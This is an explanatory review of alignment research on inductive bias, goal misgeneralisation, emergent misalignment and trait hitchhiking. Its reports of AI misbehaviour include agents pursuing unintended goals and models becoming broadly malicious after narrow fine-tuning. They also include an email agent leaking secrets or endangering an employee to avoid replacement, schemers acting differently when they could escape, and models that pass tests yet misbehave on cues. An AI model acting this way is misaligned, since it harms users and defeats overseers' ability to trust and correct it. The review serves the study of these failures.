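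Only the account in the top row describes a plausible person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it's also much longer than the implausible ones, because it has to state how large every mistake is. For example, in one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of values and errors must also settle questions that behaviour leaves open. People in different cultures disagree about what is rational, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, while the four steps above are proved for any language in which the basic operations are short.

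"About as simple" also allows large differences in probability. The proofs show that the lengths differ by at most some constant number of bits, but each extra bit halves the probability. If the two minus signs add 10 bits, an observer would still favour the ordinary Ann over the reversed one by 1,024 to 1. But the proofs don't establish which of the two is shorter, since reversing the reversed Ann gives back the original. So Ann and her opposite need not be equally probable, but there is no general guarantee that simplicity favours the right one.

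A defender of the pointer can answer that people's behaviour includes what they say about each other. Ann's friends would say that she wants to eat less sugar and gives in to temptation, and a good model of people would predict that they'd say it. The learner could therefore point to those judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann anticipate something like this and reply that the judgements shift with context, so the pointer has to specify whose judgement, asked when and how. That seems correct, but the specification may take hundreds of bits rather than a million, and nobody appears to have measured it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, beyond simplicity, people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, and that a machine needs some of these too.

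### What random parameters compute

An architecture, meaning the way a network's units are arranged and connected, serves as the language. Each setting of the parameters makes the network compute some function from inputs to outputs, and many settings produce the same function. Researchers call this correspondence the parameter-function map.

A single unit is enough to show how a uniform prior over parameters can produce a very uneven prior over functions. The unit takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 whenever $b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is above zero. If *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the unit outputs 1 for every pair of inputs with probability 13/48, and outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 with probability 1/48. Of the 16 possible functions of two such inputs, the two that never change their output together take up 13/24 of the parameter space.

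Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this for a larger network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The network had seven inputs of 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. The inputs can take 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The function ranked *r*-th by frequency had a probability close to 1/(89*r*). If that pattern holds for every function, the most common one appears about once in 89 draws, and the rarest is less probable by about 39 orders of magnitude.

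To measure simplicity, they wrote out each function's 128 outputs as a string and recorded how well a standard compression method could shorten it. All of the common functions had low complexity. This fits a theoretical bound,

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where $\tilde K$ is the approximate complexity, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. Apart from those two constants, it has the form of the simplicity prior. The theory doesn't prove that a given network is biased. It implies that if a network of this kind is strongly biased, its common functions will be simple ones.

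A bias towards each simple function still doesn't ensure a simple result, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows as $2^K$. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, then together they have a probability proportional to

$$2^K\times2^{-\alpha K}=2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

When α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. When α is 0.9, functions of complexity 110 are together 1,024 times as probable as those of complexity 10.

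In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary networks come close to this exact cancellation, and they tested what happens without it. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations, weakening the bias in some by widening the spread of starting parameters. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among them uniformly did no better than chance on the other 64 combinations. Networks with the normal bias did well on simple target functions, networks with the weakened bias did significantly worse on them, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. Even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to outweigh the number of complex ones. Weakening the bias in the same way also reduced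 accuracy on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals).

If values work the same way, "simpler values are more likely" might be true of individual values but not of simple values as a group. Any particular simple value might be far more probable than any particular complex one, and the learner might still be almost certain to end up with a complex value.

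### Guessing until the network fits

These priors describe untrained networks. Applying them to learning requires knowing which functions remain after training, and whether the optimiser adds a strong bias of its own. Mingard and colleagues found in 2020 that training picks functions at nearly the rates that random sampling would. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* by removing the optimiser. They drew each of a network's more than 10,000 parameters at random between −1 and 1, and discarded the network unless it classified all its training images correctly. This is impractical for large training sets. With two classes, random guesses label 32 images correctly only about once in four billion attempts, so they used between 2 and 32 images.

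Networks found by guessing parameters did about as well on new images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps. The researchers explained this with the volume hypothesis, which is that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up far more of the space. The result depends on comparing networks with similar loss, a measure of both whether and how confidently they fit the training data. Guessing mostly finds networks with higher loss, and SGD does much better when the comparison doesn't account for this difference.

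Peleg and Hein (2024) disputed the result in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They repeated the guessing with different parameter distributions and found that it generalised worse than SGD. They attributed the earlier finding to how the networks were initialised and the loss rescaled. However, simulation methods borrowed from molecular dynamics, which can handle much more training data, supported the volume hypothesis.

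Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They used networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each either +1 or −1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Random guessing would never succeed with networks this large, so they ran a random walk that flips a few parameters at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. From the amount of steering needed, they could estimate how many parameter settings have each combination. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. So the optimiser seems to matter most when data are scarce, and the architecture relatively more as the amount of data increases.

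There is now some theory behind this. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width *W* and depth *D* whose parameters come uniformly at random from all the settings that fit *n* training examples. If a smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* could reproduce the true rule, then with high probability the large random network errs on new examples at a rate of at most about

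$$\frac{wdWD}{n}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, with the leftover parameters free to vary, and these copies crowd out the bad solutions. The guarantee survives some wrong labels, with a higher error. But the pattern isn't universal. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) shows that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of network learning, the volume hypothesis fails for wide networks and holds for deep ones.

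### Poisoned networks

The "poisoned" networks mentioned earlier show that bad solutions exist. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) compared a poisoned network with a normally trained one that had the same architecture and starting parameters. Both were trained on photographs of house numbers and got 100% of the training images right. On new images, the normal network scored 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%.

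The choice of optimiser doesn't seem to be the main reason ordinary training avoids such solutions. Huang and colleagues trained a network with 13 methods, two of which used no gradients, and every trained network generalised far better than a linear model. The linear model had about 298,000 parameters, slightly more than a comparable neural network. Both fit the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but the linear model classified only 49% of new images correctly, compared with 92% for the neural network.

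Their explanation is that good solutions occupy a much larger volume of parameter space than bad ones. They started from each solution, moved in 3,000 random directions, and recorded how far they could go before the loss rose above 0.1. The region around a good solution was somewhat wider, and with so many dimensions, a small difference in width makes a huge difference in volume. With 270,000 parameters, a region 10% narrower in every direction has a volume smaller by a factor of about $10^{12{,}000}$. For the house numbers, they estimated that the good regions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the bad ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set noticeably shrank the region.

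Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose refined the method in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They measured the region around the trained parameters in which the network's behaviour stays nearly the same, whether or not its answers are right, and used information from the optimiser to find the directions in which the region is longest. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated that a random draw from the starting distribution would land in this region with probability 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Written as $2^{-L}$, that probability corresponds to a description length $L$ of about 1.2 billion bits. The region shrinks during training, which makes sense if the model is learning more. A poisoned image network had a larger region than a normal one for much of training, then a smaller one from around step 30,000, when its performance on new images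 also got worse.

Simple versions of this method usually give volume estimates that are millions of orders of magnitude too low, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how accurate their improved estimates are. The method also measures only the region around one solution, while the probability of a bad outcome depends on the total volume of all the bad regions. If bad regions vastly outnumbered good ones, their small size might not matter. The random sampling experiments are more informative here because they estimate total volume.

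### From functions to values

All of these experiments measure functions from inputs to outputs, on tasks such as sorting small images. None measures how probable a value is, and it is a considerable step to apply their results to values.

A simple goal can require a very complicated function. The goal of winning at chess can be stated in a few lines, as can the goal of losing, but a network that plays well has to compute far more than that. A network's bias toward simplicity applies to everything it computes, including its knowledge and its skill at planning, and the goal may account for a tiny part of the total complexity.

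The way these studies define a function also hides differences in what a system values. Mingard and colleagues identify a function by its outputs on the training and test inputs. A robot that wants red things and a robot that wants balls would count as the same function if every test took place in the red-ball room. The poisoned networks have the same limitation as the addition example, in that an ordinary test exposes overfitting but not an unintended goal.

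Belrose and Pope try to apply what we know about networks to scheming. They note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They add that scheming seems to need long chains of reasoning, which would be hard for networks that behave like collections of shallower ones. Both points are reasonable but hard to weigh. A language model changes its entire answer when one word of a request changes from "French" to "German", so networks can't be strongly biased against sharp changes in general. And models that reason step by step in text can carry out long chains of reasoning without a deep network.

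Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates may eventually help detect scheming. To use them on the red-ball robot, we would build one network that fetches red things and another that fetches balls, check that both behave perfectly in the original room, and measure which takes up more of the parameter space. It would be easier to train many robots in that room and then offer each a blue ball and a red cube.

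## Which goal a system learns when its training fits several

Researchers have run many experiments like the one with the robots, mostly on video-game agents and language models. They choose two goals that earn the same reward throughout training, train a system until it does well, and then put it somewhere the two goals require different actions. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation if the system skilfully pursues a goal that its developers didn't intend. Merely getting stuck is a different kind of failure and gives little evidence about the system's goals.

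As in the red-ball room, both goals predict the rewarded behaviour equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a Bayesian observer's odds don't change. If trained systems still end up with one goal much more often than the other, the cause must be the learner's bias, which includes its architecture, its starting parameters and anything left over from earlier training.

Training resembles Bayesian updating only in part. A Bayesian observer keeps odds on several hypotheses at once, whereas a trained network has a single set of parameters and may pursue a mixture of two goals. Examples that fit both goals equally well leave the observer's odds between them unchanged, but they still change the network. Each update strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action, so a slight early leaning towards one goal can grow. An observer who multiplies likelihood ratios reaches the same odds whatever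 the order of the data, but a network can lose what it learned first. In RL, the agent's own choices also determine which situations it meets.

### Coins, corners and keys

The best-known early example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

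An agent that runs to the right will still bump into many coins, so its success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, but the difference could reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated the accidental rate by making the coin invisible. Their trained agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so it may also have learned to pursue coins weakly.

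Agents became much more likely to go for the coin when a little of the training was unambiguous, with the coin placed randomly in 2% of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make agents collect coins anywhere.

Other unintended goals were harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, and it learned to head for the corner, like the mouse described earlier. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A Bayesian observer who initially gave any reasonable probability to the cheese being the goal would have switched much sooner, since a single episode with the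 cheese elsewhere is strong evidence against the corner being the goal. Presumably heading for the corner still earned most of the reward, so there was little pressure to change.

In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards.

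One training run can also produce different goals in two parts of the same system. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the actor reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor seems to have learned "go right", while the critic learned something more like "be at the wall".

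### A thousand maze agents

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The obvious interpretation is that the agent had learned to pursue colour more than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the comparison had been unfair because the agent saw a shrunken version of the screen, in which lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The researchers redrew the objects and used much smaller mazes, which cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes and made it practical to train more than 1,000 agents.

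The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. This is hard to explain if the agents valued yellow, since neither line was yellow.

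The explanation probably lies in how the agents detected colour. A screen image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by watching only the green grid. To that agent, a green line looks just like the target and a red line is very hard to see. Another agent can do equally well by watching the red grid, and the training favours neither. When the researchers removed the background patterns and gave agents a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents' preferences between the red and green lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line.

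The agents mostly differed over which grid they used, so "colour or shape" was a poor list of candidates, though people would naturally write down those two. An observer who gave colour and shape a probability of one half each would have been wrong about both the odds and the options.

Some agents also developed rare preferences. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and clearly preferred purple lines. A study with 100 runs has about an 82% chance of missing a preference that appears once in 512 runs, and studies of language models usually have between one and four runs.

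### Two reasons to like cream cheese

A language model has already learned a lot before it is trained on an ambiguous task, so researchers can change its bias by changing the text it learns from beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model. They trained one copy on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie.

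Afterwards, the first model tended to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed weaker versions of these tendencies.

That last comparison is important, because a model that reads many documents in favour of America might become more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and separated the two effects. For a trait *T*, such as the rate of pro-American answers, they calculated

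$$T(\text{both})-T(\text{cheese only})-T(\text{documents only})+T(\text{neither})$$

This is above zero only if the documents and the cheese conversations together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Of the twelve combinations of model and value, six gave a clearly positive result, one was marginal, and five showed no clear effect. The pattern was also erratic, with Llama showing the largest effect for America and none for affordability, and Mistral Nemo showing the largest for affordability and none for America. These were single runs and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the materials, so the original result may well be right for its own setting. But language models don't seem to show the effect reliably.

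Li, Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on a more practical problem. They wanted conversational training to carry over to an email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Combining ordinary training on good conversations with training on documents about the reasons for behaving well reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the conversations nor the documents alone came close to these reductions.

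### Crews for trading ships

Baines and colleagues built a larger test in which a language model acts as a dispatcher in an invented world and chooses a crew for each trading voyage. The model could follow a charter, which first excludes unqualified crews and then favours those that have had fewer voyages that year, with further rules for ties. Or it could maximise profit by picking the cheapest crew. The charter does not mention cost, so the researchers could adjust prices to make the two rules agree or disagree.

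Before training on the task, one copy of the model read documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, another read about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control copy read unrelated text. Each copy then learned from 8,192 example decisions. In the ambiguous version, both rules gave the right answer every time. In the other versions, the rules disagreed on 164 of the examples (2%), and those examples favoured one of the rules. The table gives the results for the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, on new cases where the rules disagreed. The first number in each cell is how often the model chose the charter's crew, and the second is how often it chose the cheapest. In the remaining cases, the model picked another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

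| What the model read first | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Unrelated text | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit documents | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

The ambiguous column is a strong demonstration that a model's earlier reading can determine which of two goals it learns from the same examples. The control model, which is the best guide to what would have happened without that reading, leaned towards profit, but not heavily.

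Baines and colleagues emphasise how easily a few examples undo this. The model read 190 million tokens about the charter, but 164 examples cut its charter-following from 90% to 13%. This is less surprising from a Bayesian point of view. A dispatcher who follows the charter would almost never make those 164 choices, so together they are overwhelming evidence that the goal is profit, while the other 8,028 examples favour neither goal. Baines and colleagues also describe the preference as reversing in both directions, but the model that had read about profit still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's choice.

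If we loosely treat how often a model follows each rule as its odds on the two goals, the same table shows how closely training resembles Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence should multiply every model's odds by the same factor. The 164 charter examples fit this well, raising the odds of charter-following about 13-fold in the control model and about 15-fold in the model that had read about profit. The 164 profit examples fit it badly, lowering those odds about 12-fold in the control model but about 80-fold in the model that had read about the charter.

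It also fails for the ambiguous examples, which should not have changed the odds. Before seeing any examples, the control model chose the charter's crew 16% of the time and the cheapest crew 7%. Afterwards it chose them 37% and 55% of the time, so it went from favouring the charter to favouring profit, even though the examples favoured neither rule. Some of this change must have come from the model learning to do the task, since more than half of its earlier answers were unreadable. But the examples also seem to have made one rule easier to learn than the other.

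As the researchers made the charter's crew more expensive, the charter-reading model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew at about the same rate. When the training included the 2% of examples that favoured profit, the model's willingness to follow the charter fell sharply as the extra cost rose. Asking the two versions about their preferences would not have revealed this difference, because they knew the charter equally well and were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making money.

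The effect of the documents depends on the model and on what the documents contain. They had no effect on Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, at any amount tested. In the 12-billion-parameter version, charter-following after ambiguous examples rose from 18% with 1 million tokens of documents to 65% with 50 million. Replacing the documents that worked through example decisions with general descriptions of the charter lowered the 65% to 37%, compared with 22% for the control. Much of the effect may therefore come from imitating examples in the documents rather than from learning a motive.

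In another test, the researchers trained models on charter-following examples in which only five of the charter's seven clauses for deciding between crews ever mattered. Those examples fit "follow the charter" and "follow these five clauses" equally well. On cases that depended on the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose in line with the charter 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

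All of these results came from supervised fine-tuning, and with RL the effect nearly vanished. The RL experiment used a different model, Gemma 4 26B, which was less responsive from the start. After supervised training on ambiguous examples, it followed the charter 40% of the time if it had read about the charter and 20% if it hadn't, according to the full results, though the researchers report a 34-point gap elsewhere. After RL on ambiguous cases, the gap was 8 points and both versions mostly chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing before answering leaned moderately towards the charter, and this lean shrank slightly during RL. It often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew.

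Most of these figures come from one training run each, but the control models provide a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, control runs that differed in the amount of unrelated text followed the charter between 26% and 43% of the time. Noise could easily explain a gap of 8 points, but not the gap between 90% and 5%.

### From insecure code to general malice

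In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an unintended case of ambiguous training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes and reproduces it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that a survey of experts before the result was published showed it was highly unexpected.

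The insecure code fits several descriptions of what the assistant favours. It may favour bad code in particular, bad answers to technical questions, or harming the user whenever it can. These preferences all produce the same answers in training, but they can produce different answers when a user asks how to make money quickly. Before 2025, most people would presumably have expected the assistant to learn only the narrow preference for bad code.

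Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the training data doesn't have to be code to produce broad misalignment. They generated wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Every set produced broad misalignment, but correct answers to the same questions didn't. A model fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous ones.

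Wang and colleagues got the same result when they trained the reasoning model o3-mini with RL, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A model that copies answers from a malicious source might pick up the malice from small details of the writing, but a reward score contains far less information than a written answer and can't transmit such details. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

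They found evidence for such a representation by decomposing the network's internal activity into many features and looking for ones that became more active after the bad training. One of these, which they call a toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the origins of similar features in four open models by searching a million web documents for text connected with the features. They kept finding stories about villains and domination.

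### Why the broad lesson might be easier

If the network already has something like a villain character, it can fit training data made up of bad car advice with one adjustment, playing the villain more often. To give bad answers about cars and good answers about everything else, it would have to learn a condition as well as a behaviour. The broad solution could therefore be simpler for that network, even though "bad car advice" looks like the simpler description to a person.

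Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tested this idea in 2026. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. So a narrow solution exists, but ordinary training tends not to reach it.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice using different schedules for the size of the updates, hoping that some would lead to a less harmful solution. No schedule produced a model that fit the advice equally well and behaved noticeably better elsewhere. This is only modest evidence for a strong bias towards the broad solution, because they varied only the schedule and used only one dataset.

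They also trained on real answers from a chemistry forum. Both upvoted and downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. Part of what looks like learned malice may therefore be the loss of earlier safety training, which almost any further training can erode. But the matched correct answers in Wang and colleagues' experiments caused no broad misalignment, so this loss can't be the whole explanation.

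### How far the misalignment spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on bad data tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were further from that data. This is evidence against the idea that such a model has simply become a villain, because it should then be about equally harmful on every subject. They measured the distance of each of 822 test prompts from the bad data using the original model's internal activity. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each network, which probably makes the correlation look stronger, but the pattern held in every combination.

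Models that were simply instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li, Dai and colleagues take this as evidence against the persona account. They also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content, for example by turning medical questions into code-completion requests. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

The most direct challenge is to the idea that all misaligned models share one internal direction, a pattern of activity that makes them misbehave. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had similar directions, but the direction from insecure code was unrelated to the one from bad medical advice. Removing a medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%. This is good evidence against a single shared direction, but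 it is compatible with several overlapping villainous characters, some easier to learn from bad advice and others from insecure code.

How far harmful training generalises seems to depend more on the kind of request than on its subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on harmful examples from one combination of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising) and tested them on all twelve combinations. A model that had learned to tutor badly in one subject usually tutored badly in the others too, but was less likely to write harmful summaries. So even the broad lesson has limits, and a person listing candidate goals by topic would not predict them.

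Some results may also depend on superficial features of the data. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a faster recovery, after 40 examples of safe financial advice, and their model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. They studied only one model. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their result counts more against claims that it is easy to repair than against the effect itself.

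Training meant to correct a model's misbehavior also fits more than one goal. If a certain cue never appears in the examples of good behavior, they fit "behave well unless the cue appears" just as closely as "behave well". *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which some remedies produced the conditional version, so models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts.

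### The starting model

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on the same thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Both extremes may be misleading, because Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence, and the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched. The other six models still ranged from 0.079 to 0.306, so how broadly misaligned a model becomes after training on bad advice depends on the model as well as the advice.

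In Wang and colleagues' experiments, earlier safety training had little effect on misalignment under supervised training, but under RL, models without it became much more misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because the model learns from its own attempts. Zhang and colleagues used the network's activity before the bad training to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how well the misaligned models answered different questions.

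Existing models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show which part of a model's history is responsible. Askin and colleagues therefore trained small networks from scratch on an artificial language. Every task in it had two acceptable kinds of answer, one of which they labelled misaligned. They first trained a network to give the other kind for every subject and task, then retrained it to give misaligned answers for a single combination of subject and task. The change spread further for tasks that the network had learned well. For a hard task, it also spread further if the pretraining data had contained a larger share of misaligned answers, even though later training had taught the network not to give them.

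## How reward changes which motivations become common

A language model can answer the same request in many ways. Some answers flatter the user, some are cautious, and some come after written reasoning about what a grader wants to see. When RL makes high-scoring answers more likely, it also makes anything else they have in common more likely, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

Breeding animals for one trait can change others. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) argues that RL does the same to language models. A trait here is any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity, and a trait hitchhikes if it spreads or fades without being a target of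 the reward.

### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequencies also describes these changes exactly. Let $P_t(x,a)$ be the probability, at training step *t*, that request *x* comes up and the model gives answer *a*. Let $s(x,a)$ be the trait score of that pair, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average level of the trait is

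$$T_t=\sum_{x,a}P_t(x,a)\,s(x,a)$$

A training update multiplies the probability of each pair by some factor $\omega=P_{t+1}/P_t$. The new probabilities still add up to 1, so the average of ω under the old probabilities is exactly 1. The new level of the trait is the average of ω*s*, which gives

$$T_{t+1}-T_t=E[\omega s]-E[s]=E[\omega s]-E[\omega]E[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

So a trait becomes more common when the update tends to strengthen the answers that show it, even if the trait did not cause the high reward.

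Suppose 10% of answers flatter the user, and an update multiplies the probability of each of these by 1.45 and of every other answer by 0.95. The average factor is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1, as it must be, and flattery rises to 14.5% of answers. For a trait that is either present or absent, with a share *p* of answers showing it, the covariance is

$$p(1-p)(\omega_1-\omega_0)$$

where $\omega_1$ and $\omega_0$ are the average factors for answers with and without the trait. Here that is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, which is the rise of 4.5 percentage points.

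If no answer shows the trait, *p* and the covariance are both zero, so selection can't make the trait more common. Selection can make a very rare trait common if training samples it. If every update favoured flattery by the same ratio of 1.45 to 0.95, flattery would reach 88% after ten updates. At that ratio, even a trait that began in one answer in a million would pass 50% after 33 updates. But training reinforces only the answers it samples, and a run that samples 12,800 answers has about a 1.3% chance of including a one-in-a-million trait even once.

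Each update in this example multiplies the odds of flattery by about 1.53, much as Bayes' rule multiplies odds by a likelihood ratio. If two kinds of answer get the same factor, the odds between them don't change. Ambiguous training would have this result if equal rewards always led to equal strengthening, but the experiments with trading-ship crews suggest that they don't.

So far the trait score of a given answer has stayed fixed. This is reasonable for flattery, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. But a trait can also be a pattern of activity inside the network, and an update can change the activity that goes with the same words. If the score changes by Δ*s*, the full Price equation is

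$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The added part is called the transmission term. In their experiment on internal activity, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers above the one they measured. This kept the term at zero, so they didn't test how large it is in ordinary training.

The equation holds for any update because it follows from the definitions. It explains a change after it has happened, but Soubki and colleagues note that it doesn't forecast one. To forecast a change, we would need to know ω in advance, including for requests unlike those in training, and ω depends on the network's inductive bias.

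### Learning to trust a hint

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a simulation with 512 requests and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, even though the reward rule stayed the same.

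They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, but the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure the hints' influence, they gave each of 512 new questions two different wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested something else.

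Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect on models trained without them or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. The Price equation, with its terms estimated from sampled answers, matched the measured change to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means the hint completely determines the answer.

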